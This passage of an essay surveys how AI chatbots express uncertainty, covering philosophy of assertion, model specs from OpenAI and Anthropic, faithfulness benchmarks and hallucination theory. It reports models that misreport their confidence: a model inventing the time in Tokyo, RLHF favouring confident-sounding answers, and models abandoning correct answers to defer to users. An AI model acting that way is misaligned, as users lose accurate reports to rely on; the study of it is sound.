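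Jeffrey's advice arguably suits chatbots better than it suited scientists, because a chatbot often knows almost nothing about the person asking. If it withholds a figure to protect a nurse's patient, a novelist who asks the same question loses a useful answer.

But Rudner's objection also applies here. Suppose the 80% comes from asking the model the same question 50 times and getting "5 mg" in 40 of the answers. With so few samples, chance could easily move the figure by ten points, and a model can also be consistently wrong. Somebody has to decide whether this evidence is good enough to show a nurse "80%", and that decision depends on what would happen if the figure were wrong.

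The number also doesn't show what the other 20% consists of. Suppose the remaining ten answers were all "0.5 mg". If 0.5 mg is the right dose, a patient who gets 5 mg receives ten times the correct amount. If those ten answers had been "4 mg" instead, the mistake would probably matter much less. The chatbot would be 80% sure of 5 mg in both cases, but the user urgently needs to hear about the alternative only in the first. Choosing which alternatives to mention therefore requires a judgement about harm, even from an adviser who follows Jeffrey and reports probabilities.

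Putting the probability into words requires another judgement. The philosopher Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientific advisers make value judgements when they have to express their probabilities using a short list of phrases such as "likely", because they must decide in which direction to round. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also took it to mean a higher probability when it described a more serious condition, deafness, than when it described insomnia, although the two were equally common. So if a chatbot warns that "it's possible the dose is lower", it is hard to predict what probability the nurse will infer.

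The best policy seems to combine the two views. High stakes are a good reason for a chatbot to search for the official label, mention the dangerous alternative or send the user to a pharmacist, but not to change the confidence it states. A chatbot that is 80% sure but says "50%" to frighten the user into checking has misreported its confidence, however good the motive. Douglas's limit, applied to advice, is that the harm a mistake would do affects how much checking the answer needs but isn't evidence about the dose.

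### What a plain statement promises

Most answers are plain statements without a probability, and philosophers have long argued about what a speaker needs in order to make such a statement properly.

Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. He points out that it is natural to challenge a plain statement by asking "How do you know?", which would be odd if the speaker hadn't claimed to know anything. He also notes that it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining", even though both halves could be true.

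Williamson also makes an argument about lotteries. Suppose a ticket has one chance in a million of winning and nobody has seen the result of the draw. It would still be wrong to tell the owner flatly that the ticket didn't win. The speaker should say that it almost certainly didn't. If Williamson is right, a high probability alone never entitles anyone to a plain statement. An 80% chance of being right about a dose clearly isn't enough, and 99.9% might not be either.

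Critics think this standard is too high. Suppose a doctor states a dose she read in a trusted reference book, but the dose was misprinted. She didn't know the dose, because what she read was false, but it seems harsh to say she shouldn't have stated it. Williamson would say that she broke the rule but has a good excuse. Philosophers who defend a weaker norm, including Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey, would say she did nothing wrong, because it was reasonable to believe the book.

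Lackey's version is useful for thinking about chatbots because it doesn't require speakers to believe what they say. In her example, a schoolteacher believes in creationism for religious reasons but knows that the scientific evidence favours evolution, and teaches her pupils evolution. Lackey thinks the teacher is doing what she should. On this view, we can judge a chatbot's answer by whether the information it has makes the answer reasonable, without first settling whether it has beliefs.

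In lectures he gave in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperation and listed maxims that cooperative speakers follow. They give as much information as the listener needs, but no more. They don't say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. They keep to what is relevant and express it clearly. Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims, and so draw conclusions that go beyond the words.

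In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer contains no epistemic marker, but the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town, because a cooperative speaker who knew would have named it.

By the same reasoning, an unneeded hedge can mislead as much as a missing one. Anyone who hears "Paris may be the capital of France" will think the speaker has doubts, even though the sentence is true. For this reason, some researchers who measure faithfulness (the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence) lower a model's score for both mistakes.

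People also hedge when they aren't in doubt. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers do it to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Someone who is sure you misunderstood a paragraph may still say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph." A user used to such phrases could easily mistake a chatbot's real doubt for politeness.

### Guesses, lucky answers and disclaimers

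Suppose the chatbot says "I don't know the dose, but my guess would be 5 mg." Even Williamson's norm allows this, since the chatbot has asserted only that 5 mg is its guess, not that it is the dose. But that assertion has to be accurate too, so a chatbot that calls all its answers guesses misdescribes the ones it has excellent grounds for. Grice would add that the guess should be worth hearing. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, and labelling it a guess doesn't make it more useful.

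A true answer can also lack grounds. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes an exchange from October 2024 in which a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model replied that it was 3:47 PM, and admitted that it had no access to the time only when the user questioned the answer. If it really had been 3:47, an accuracy test would have marked the answer right, but the model would still have broken every norm above, because it had no way of telling the time.

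A true answer is harder to judge when the chatbot can't give a source for it. Most people who know that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia can't remember where they learned it either. If a model gets 99% of such questions right, it seems to have grounds for its answers, even though the user can't inspect them. The Tokyo answer is different because the model would have been just as likely to give it at any other time of day.

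Finally, an adviser can give a blanket disclaimer. ChatGPT's website, for example, has carried a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This is true, but it doesn't turn every answer into a guess. Authors often write in a preface that some errors must remain in their book, and readers still hold them to each sentence. The disclaimer also applies equally to the capital of Mongolia and the dose of a drug so, like System A's constant 70%, it can't help the user decide which answers to check.

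### Are chatbots "bullshitters"?

DeVilling makes a more serious charge, borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. Liars have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while bullshitters care about the impression they make, not whether what they say is true. Frankfurt considered bullshitters the greater enemy of the truth.

DeVilling's argument runs roughly as follows:

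1. In RLHF, human raters tend to prefer confident and complete answers to ones that admit doubt.
2. The reward model therefore learns to score how reliable an answer seems, and not how well the evidence supports it.
3. A statement is bullshit if its confidence depends on the impression it will make and not on the evidence.
4. So RLHF produces models that bullshit, even though the models have no intentions.

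According to DeVilling, better calibration alone wouldn't solve this. A model could answer 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70% and get 35 right, while beginning every answer with "The answer is". Its internal confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but users would have no warning about the 15 wrong answers. DeVilling wants developers to train models to match their wording to their evidence, and to reward "I don't know" when confidence is low.

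This example is a good one, but it counts against the charge of bullshit. If a model is right 70% of the time when its internal confidence is 70%, its confidence tracks the truth quite well, which Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't do. A speaker who has a good idea of the odds and hides them is closer to a liar. DeVilling uses both labels for the same systems, although Frankfurt's main point was that lying and bullshitting are different.

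DeVilling can reply that the reward, not the model's probabilities, is indifferent to truth. But the paper overstates this when it says that truth plays no part in the reward. Raters can reject falsehoods they notice, and developers reward many reasoning models for correct final answers, though this may still encourage guessing.

The evidence is also thin, and DeVilling acknowledges that the examples are only illustrations. In one, a coding assistant writes code for a library called FastJSON that doesn't exist. But the user had called the library "hypothetical", so the assistant may partly have been playing along. DeVilling also cites a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over answers from doctors. DeVilling suggests that style drove the preference, but nobody in the study assessed accuracy separately, so the chatbot's answers could also have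 been more accurate.

DeVilling's remedy also has problems. The paper compares a forecaster whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time with one who says "It might rain", and concludes that only the second respects the public's need to know about uncertainty. This seems backwards, because "60%" is much more informative than "might". The paper also proposes that models make plain statements above 90% confidence, add a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and put their doubt first below 60%. This leaves no wording for confidence between 80% and 90%, and a small change in the confidence estimate for the drug dose could easily put it in that range.

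DeVilling also proposes a measure, the ratio of how confident an answer sounds to how well the evidence supports it. A ratio near 1 would be ideal, a much higher one would mean the wording is overconfident, and a much lower one would mean it hedges too much. DeVilling concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure how well the evidence supports an answer. Matching a model's words to its internal confidence is a more modest aim, but it would deal with the 50-question example, and researchers can already test for it.

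### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both cover uncertainty. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, included a rule of thumb that ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

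The order is sensible, but what a model should do also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose a confident right answer earns 2 points, a hedged right answer 1 and no answer 0. The table shows the expected score for a model with an 80% chance of being right, using three ways of marking wrong answers. All three fit OpenAI's ranking.

| Hedged wrong answer | Confident wrong answer | Expected if confident | Expected if hedged | Best choice |
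|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Answer confidently |
| −1 | −10 | −0.4 | 0.6 | Hedge |
| −5 | −10 | −0.4 | −0.2 | Don't answer |

So the ranking leaves Rudner's question open. Somebody still has to decide how bad a wrong answer would be, and that decision will differ between a drug dose and a pub quiz question.

In February 2025, OpenAI added that models should by default express doubt in ordinary conversational language, but give percentages to users who ask for them or would benefit from them in technical work. Models should mention doubt when it would, or should, affect what the user does, and take particular care when the stakes are high. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives wrong medication doses as an example of a mistake a model might make, and lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm.

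But the instruction to express uncertainty had little authority. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it as a "guideline", below the "user"-level instructions not to lie and to avoid factual errors. As OpenAI explains, users and developers have to override a user-level instruction explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, asking a model to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Similarly, a model might treat a request for one-word answers as overriding the guideline to express uncertainty.

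OpenAI has revised the rules several times since. Its *Model Release Notes* record a new section in August 2026 called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the latest version, released on 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to Jeffrey's division of labour, in which the adviser supplies the information and the user decides.

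Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes calibration part of honesty. Claude should hold each claim with the confidence that the evidence supports, even when this puts it at odds with official bodies, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also admit doubt or ignorance when relevant. Anthropic objects to needless caveats and to answers that are deliberately vague to avoid controversy.

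The two companies differ most clearly over lucky answers. If a model is 80% sure of 5 mg, states it plainly and turns out to be right, that is the best outcome in OpenAI's 2024 ranking. By Anthropic's standard, the model has still made a mistake, because it sounded surer than it was. Anthropic's standard is better for a single answer, since the model can't know in advance whether it will be lucky. Anthropic also treats honesty as almost an absolute rule, while OpenAI's 2025 instruction to express uncertainty could be overridden by a hint in the conversation. More generally, thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees OpenAI as writing rules for action and Anthropic as trying to shape a character.

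Anthropic wants Claude to admit doubt "when relevant" but doesn't specify how unsure Claude must be, and OpenAI's ranking doesn't set a threshold either, so both companies leave a lot to the model's judgement. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, as Newsroom America reports. That is harmless for headings and emoji, but a model that also treated hedging as style might drop its hedges for users who dislike them, which would conflict with the new emphasis on honesty.

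Written rules also don't guarantee the behaviour. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A model can follow either company's rules on uncertainty only if it can estimate its confidence reasonably well and put that estimate into words.

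## Do a model's words match its confidence?

A chatbot can use "probably" to tell people how sure it is only if they know roughly what it means by the word. People often disagree, without noticing, about what such words mean, even when they choose the words together.

### What "probable" means to people

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department colleague soon asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials who had approved the wording, what odds it stood for. Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about 65%, and that his questioner had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all agreed to the phrase, and found that the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

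Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings. They started with eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence analysts work with could never support such fine distinctions, and cut the list to five:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
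| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility". Some analysts liked the table, some laughed at it, and some, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that it gave ordinary language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that the poets had one strong argument, that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. He soon gave up on getting everyone to adopt the table. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement about what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other expressions.

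The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted an official scale on which "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand this scale in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They showed 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel meant, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. Among the 65 people who saw no guide to the scale, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%. Among another 67 who could open the panel's definitions at any time with a click, only 6% did.

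That test is strict, since someone who thinks "very likely" means 85% to 95% fails it. Half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a second negative, which could confuse any reader. But the sentences with "very likely" didn't have this problem, and people's single best estimates also fell outside the official ranges, always towards the middle of the scale.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports the same result from a much larger study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu teaches, the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the range next to the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped more than providing a separate table. For the most extreme phrases, this format doubled the share of readings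 that fitted the guidelines, but only to about a third.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommends always printing the numbers and redefining the phrases to match how people already use them. When Budescu's group based ranges on how Americans use the four phrases, about 40% of Australian and British readers' interpretations fell within them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

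A chatbot can therefore follow an official dictionary of probability words and still be misunderstood. If it is 92% sure and says "very likely", it has used the panel's scale correctly, but many users will think it is about 70% sure. So researchers who test chatbots' wording usually try to measure how confident it would sound to a reader.

### Accuracy and internal confidence

Linguistic calibration is how well the confidence a model expresses in words matches the share of its answers that are correct. Faithfulness is how well that expressed confidence matches the model's internal confidence. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

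System B from the first section got 70 of 100 answers right. Its internal confidence was 95% for 60 of the answers and 32.5% for the other 40. If it began every answer with "probably", and readers took this to mean 70%, its linguistic calibration would be perfect, because 70% of its "probably" answers would be right. But its wording wouldn't be faithful, because it would understate the model's confidence by 25 points for 60 answers and overstate it by 37.5 points for the rest. Users couldn't tell from the wording which answers to check, even though the model's internal confidence differed between the two groups.

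A hypothetical System D has learned many popular misconceptions. Its internal confidence is 95% for all 100 answers, and it begins each with "almost certainly", which readers take to mean 95%. Only 60 of the answers are right. System D's wording is perfectly faithful to its internal confidence but overconfident by 35 percentage points.

To fix System B, the developer only has to change its wording to match its internal confidence. System D's wording already does, so the developer has to make that confidence more accurate or correct for its past errors.

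To measure linguistic calibration, researchers must turn wording into numbers. Tao and colleagues had four chatbots write sentences with varying degrees of doubt, paid people to rate the confidence of 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. They then applied it to answers from current models. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5-mini was right only about 20% of the time, and its ordinary wording had a calibration error of 48 points. Telling it to hedge when unsure reduced the error to 34 points. On two easier sets of questions, the same instruction reduced the error from 25 points to 21 and from 29 to 23.

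The researchers calculated these figures as if each sentence had one meaning. To remove careless ratings, they threw out any far from the average and kept only about 12,800 of the 50,000 collected. Some of the discarded ratings probably came from people who had read the sentence carefully but understood it differently, as Budescu's volunteers did.

### How researchers score faithfulness

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that Gal Yona and two colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose a model answers a question about Barack Obama with "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961."

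1. A second model splits the answer into separate claims. Here there are two: that Obama is an American politician, and that he was born in 1961.
2. The second model rates how decisive the wording of each claim is, from 0 to 1. It might give the first claim 1.0 and the second, because of "possibly", 0.5.
3. The researchers put the same question to the first model 20 more times. The second model checks each new answer against each claim, and counts 1 if the answer supports the claim, 0 if it doesn't and 0.5 if it can't tell. The average is the internal confidence. If all 20 answers support the first claim, its confidence is 1.0. If 14 support the second claim, 2 are unclear and 4 disagree, its confidence is 15/20, or 0.75.
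4. For each claim, the researchers take the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence. The score for the answer is 1 minus the average gap. The gaps here are 0 and 0.25, so the score is 0.875.

To score a model on a set of questions, the researchers sort its answers into ten groups by internal confidence and weight each group equally. Otherwise, a model that was sure of nearly everything could score well by always sounding sure, and the score would show little about how it behaves when it is in doubt.

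If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so its score for each answer equals its internal confidence. Averaged evenly over confidence levels from 0 to 1, its score is 0.5. If a model instead gives one-claim answers that are all half-hedged, with a decisiveness of 0.5, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. A model can therefore score 0.75 even when its hedging doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

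The decisiveness ratings are also rough. Liu and colleagues compared them with human ratings of the same texts and found correlations of about 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Confident wording, whatever the confidence

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten sets of questions about general knowledge, science, maths and other subjects. When the models weren't told to express doubt, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, roughly what they would get by never hedging. They often didn't hedge at all, and their average decisiveness was close to 1.0 even when they were very uncertain.

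Simple instructions to express uncertainty helped a little. The researchers tried four, and the wording made little difference. Even when they picked the best one for each model and set of questions, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62. They then tried twelve more elaborate approaches, such as worked examples, requests for step-by-step reasoning, or the promise of a reward for matching words to confidence. The best of these raised a model's average by up to 0.08, but none worked in every case.

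The paper's own method, also called MetaFaith, did better. A strong model such as GPT-4o writes an instruction that describes the chatbot as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedged language. The developer adds this to the instructions the chatbot receives before every conversation, so the chatbot needs no further training. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.57 with a simple instruction to 0.75, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.60 to about 0.73. Accuracy hardly changed, and human judges preferred the new answers 83% of the time.

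Liu and colleagues think describing the chatbot as self-aware is crucial. But when they removed that description and kept only the examples of hedging, GPT-4o-mini still scored about 0.69 and Gemini 0.67. At least half of the improvement therefore came from showing the models how to hedge. A model that half-hedged every answer could also score 0.75, so the scores don't prove that the models hedged the right answers.

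The researchers also tested three methods that developers use to match a model's confidence to its accuracy. One, a simple rescaling, raised faithfulness in some cases and lowered it in others. The other two made it much worse. GPT-4o-mini's score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one and 0.21 with the other. So a developer who has matched a model's confidence to its accuracy can't assume that the model's words reflect that confidence.

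### Does "perhaps" mean something else to a model?

All these scores depend on the assumption that a model's words mean what people take them to mean. A model might instead use words consistently but in its own way. If it said "perhaps" only when it was about 90% sure, its answers would seem too doubtful, but anyone who knew how it used the word could interpret them correctly.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They prompted the models to use an epistemic marker when unsure, then averaged each model's internal confidence across all the sentences in which it used a given marker. If a model's "perhaps" sentences averaged 70% confidence, they took 70% as the meaning of "perhaps" for that model on those questions. They treated plain statements as one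 more marker.

The translations worked fairly well within one set of questions. For GPT-5, they differed from its internal confidence in new answers by 11 points on average. But when the researchers applied the meanings from one set of questions to another, the average error rose to 26 points. One reason seems to be that the same marker tended to go with higher confidence on sets of questions that a model found easier. A user who learned what a chatbot means by "perhaps" from geography questions could therefore misjudge its confidence on maths questions.

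For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error across sets was only 12 points, but the average confidence behind its different markers hardly varied, with a spread of about 8% of their mean. If "I think", "perhaps" and a plain statement all go with nearly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn little from which one the model uses.

For most of the models, the markers ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, with a correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out plain statements, the correlation dropped to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, a large open model. So users can give some weight to whether these models hedge, but not much to whether they say "perhaps" or "I think".

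Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style instruction on four models. In all four, the average confidence behind the different markers became more alike. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the spread shrank from 22% of the mean to 15%. We would expect this if the instruction mainly made models hedge more, without making them choose their hedges more carefully.

The study dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover newer models. Larger models used markers more consistently than smaller ones from the same family, but they were no better at giving different markers different meanings. The problem therefore may not disappear as models improve.

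### Choosing the words afterwards

Another approach is to let the model answer as usual and fix the wording later. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps:

1. They estimate how sure the model is, for example by asking the question 20 times and seeing how often the answers agree.
2. They correct the estimate using past questions with known answers. If the model was right only 60% of the time when 90% of its answers agreed, a 90% becomes a 60%.
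3. They look up phrases that readers would take to mean about 60%. Their phrase list records how much readings of each phrase vary as well as the average.
4. Another model rewrites the answer using these phrases.

This could help System D, whose words already match its internal confidence, because the second step would show that the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right only about 60% of the time. The rewritten answers would no longer match the model's raw internal confidence, but they would be more useful to someone deciding whether to believe them.

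Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. With agreement between answers as the measure of confidence, it cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the questions. When they learned the correction from one set and used it on another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%, which matters because a chatbot's developer can't know in advance what users will ask. The method also gave better-calibrated wording than telling the models to hedge. They also report gains in "faithfulness", by which they mean how little a reader would be surprised on learning the truth, not how well the wording matches the model's internal confidence.

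The main weakness is that three small language models stood in for human readers. The same models supplied the meanings in the phrase list and judged the rewritten answers, so the method may be partly fitted to its own judges. Yeh and colleagues checked the three models against the human ratings from Tao and colleagues, but nobody yet knows whether real users would read the new answers as intended.

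### Judging their own performance

A user could avoid the ambiguity of words by asking for a number, but older models' numbers were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 typically gave confidence ratings of 90% to 100% on medical exam questions, whether their answers were right or wrong. But the probabilities they assigned to their answer tokens were above 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a test on China's nursing exam, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 67 of its 71 wrong answers.

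These models seem to have had some information about their own errors that their answers didn't convey. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* says that people and models both tend to be overconfident when asked for a percentage, but that part of the models' problem may likewise be that their answers don't express their doubt.

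*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies by psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University comparing chatbots with people. Both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified Pictionary-style sketches, and answered factual questions. They also rated their confidence and estimated their total scores, and the researchers compared these judgments with how they did.

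The chatbots didn't always do worse than people. In the football study, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67.1% of its predictions right and got 66.4%. Its estimates for individual weeks were off by 9 points on average, while the average person's were off by 16. Google's Bard was less well calibrated, estimating 65.7% and getting 56.7%. ChatGPT made only nine weekly estimates, though, and football is an unusual subject because anyone who picks the favourites can expect to be right about two-thirds of the time.

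The clearest difference was in what happened after a task. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the research, quotes Trent Cash's example of people who expect to get 18 questions right and actually get 15. Afterwards they would typically guess about 16. They would still be overconfident, but less so. The chatbots tended to become more overconfident, if anything. The worst case was Gemini in the sketching game:

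| Gemini's score on 20 sketches | Average |
|---|---|
| Predicted beforehand | 10.03 |
| Actual | 0.93 |
| Estimated afterwards | 14.40 |

ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches on average, about as many as people did.

Cash and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people can remember how a task felt, such as whether an answer came easily. Chatbots presumably have no such feelings to go on, though they can learn from training which kinds of question are hard. This would explain why ChatGPT could make a sensible estimate for football, where general knowledge about the sport is enough, and why Gemini couldn't detect that it had just failed at nearly every sketch.

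The researchers collected the data over two years using free versions of the chatbots, beginning with models from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Estimating a total score is also different from judging confidence in one answer, so a model could be good at identifying its doubtful answers and still be bad at estimating its total score.

### "Are you sure?"

Many users check an answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Ideally, it would keep its right answers and reconsider its wrong ones. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested this with 200 maths and reasoning questions. They challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!", giving no reason to doubt it. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were right before and after each challenge.

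| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 72 of its 133 right answers when asked "Are you sure?" and corrected only 6 of its wrong ones. A user who always asked this would have ended up with about half as many right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well when asked the same question but gave up 93 right answers when told it was wrong.

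A user's objection is some evidence that an answer is wrong, so changing the answer isn't always a mistake. But the evidence has to be strong to outweigh high confidence. If a model is 90% sure, the odds in its favour are nine to one, so an objection should bring its confidence below 50% only if users are more than nine times as likely to object to its wrong answers as to its right ones. "You are wrong!" might come from a teacher with the answer sheet. "Are you sure?" is much weaker evidence, since people often ask it when they don't know the answer.

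GPT-5.2 gave up 72 right answers after the question but only 30 after the contradiction. This is the opposite of what it should have done by this reasoning, so it can't have been weighing the objections sensibly. Saadat and Nemzer suspect that models learn during training to defer to users.

Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model how confident it was in its answer, from 1 to 100. A model gained that many points if the answer was right and lost that many if it was wrong. The average score per question was 69.0 for Gemini, 42.7 for GPT-5.2 and 39.4 for Claude. They take Gemini's high score as a sign of good calibration.

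That conclusion doesn't follow, because this way of scoring rewards exaggeration, like the linear score in the first section. A model with Gemini's accuracy that gave a confidence of 100 every time would gain 100 points on each of 169 questions and lose 100 on each of the other 31, for an average of 69.0. Gemini scored exactly that, so it may have given near certainty for every answer. The same policy would have earned GPT-5.2 only 33 and Claude 31. Both scored higher, so they must have given lower confidence, on average, for their wrong answers than for their right ones.

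Gemini's reactions to the question "Are you sure?" were more informative than GPT-5.2's. Gemini corrected 7 of its 31 wrong answers and gave up only 2 of its 169 right ones, so a change of answer was a fairly good sign that its first answer had been wrong. When GPT-5.2 changed its answer, it was more often reacting to being asked than correcting a mistake.

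## Abstaining, guessing and how tests are scored

An unsure model can abstain rather than hedge, but chatbots often hallucinate instead, which means they confidently state plausible falsehoods. In the *Nature* paper that reported the PGGB test, Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of development. Pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none, and the tests that developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, so the paper is partly a developer's account of its own products.

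### False statements from true text

Models pick up some falsehoods from the internet, but Kalai and colleagues assume that every sentence in the training text is true. A model trained on such text could avoid errors by answering every question with "I don't know" or by only reciting passages it had read. But it would then be a poor model of language, because pretraining rewards a model for giving realistic probabilities to text it hasn't seen.

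The proof compares writing true statements with a task that seems easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the kind of text the model learned from, and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It marks a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

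share of false statements the model writes
≥ 2 × share of test items it misjudges − two corrections

One correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny when there are many possible false statements. The other measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the text at the cut-off, and pretraining tends to shrink it.

Suppose that someone's birthday never appeared in the training text and the model has to name a date. The best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore marks every date as invalid, which is wrong only for the true date. The true date makes up half the test, so the model misjudges 50% of the items. By the formula, it must write a false date at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time,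 which agrees with its one chance in 365 of picking the right date. The formula includes the factor of two because true statements make up only half the test, so a model that can't recognise the true date misjudges only half the items, even though nearly every date it writes is wrong.

The result is useful because researchers already know a lot about why classifiers make mistakes. Spelling follows patterns, so models learn it and seldom misspell words. Some mistakes occur because a model is badly suited to the task. The language models of the 1980s often looked only at the previous two words, so they couldn't tell whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind". If half the sentences begin "She lost it" and half "He lost it", such a model will get at least half of them wrong, however much it has read. Modern models have trouble counting letters because they process text as tokens.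 In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always said 2 or 3.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. For facts like these, the theory predicts that a base model's hallucination rate will be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

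The reason comes from a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a reader has seen 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 are of people whose birthday came up only once. Then about 20% of the next mentions will probably be of people whose birthday hasn't come up at all. A model trained on the same mentions has to guess those birthdays, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. It should rarely be wrong about Einstein's birthday or the capital of France, which appear many times in its training data. The exact theorem subtracts small allowances for chance. With 100 million training examples and a well-calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% in the birthday example, rather than 20%.

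Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem of hallucination. A base model learns how often writers abstain, but writers don't abstain on the facts the model has missed. Someone who writes an obituary, for example, knows the date of birth even if the model doesn't. A model that said "I don't know" about every birthday it hadn't seen would hallucinate less but imitate the text less accurately.

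For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say a good assistant should be "poorly calibrated", meaning that its probabilities should no longer match those of its training text. The confidence it states to users can still be well calibrated.

The theory gives a minimum rate of hallucination and doesn't account for every case. For example, models have been notorious for inventing references, even though a published article's title usually appears in many places, such as the author's web page and other articles' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such facts less reliably than a database would.

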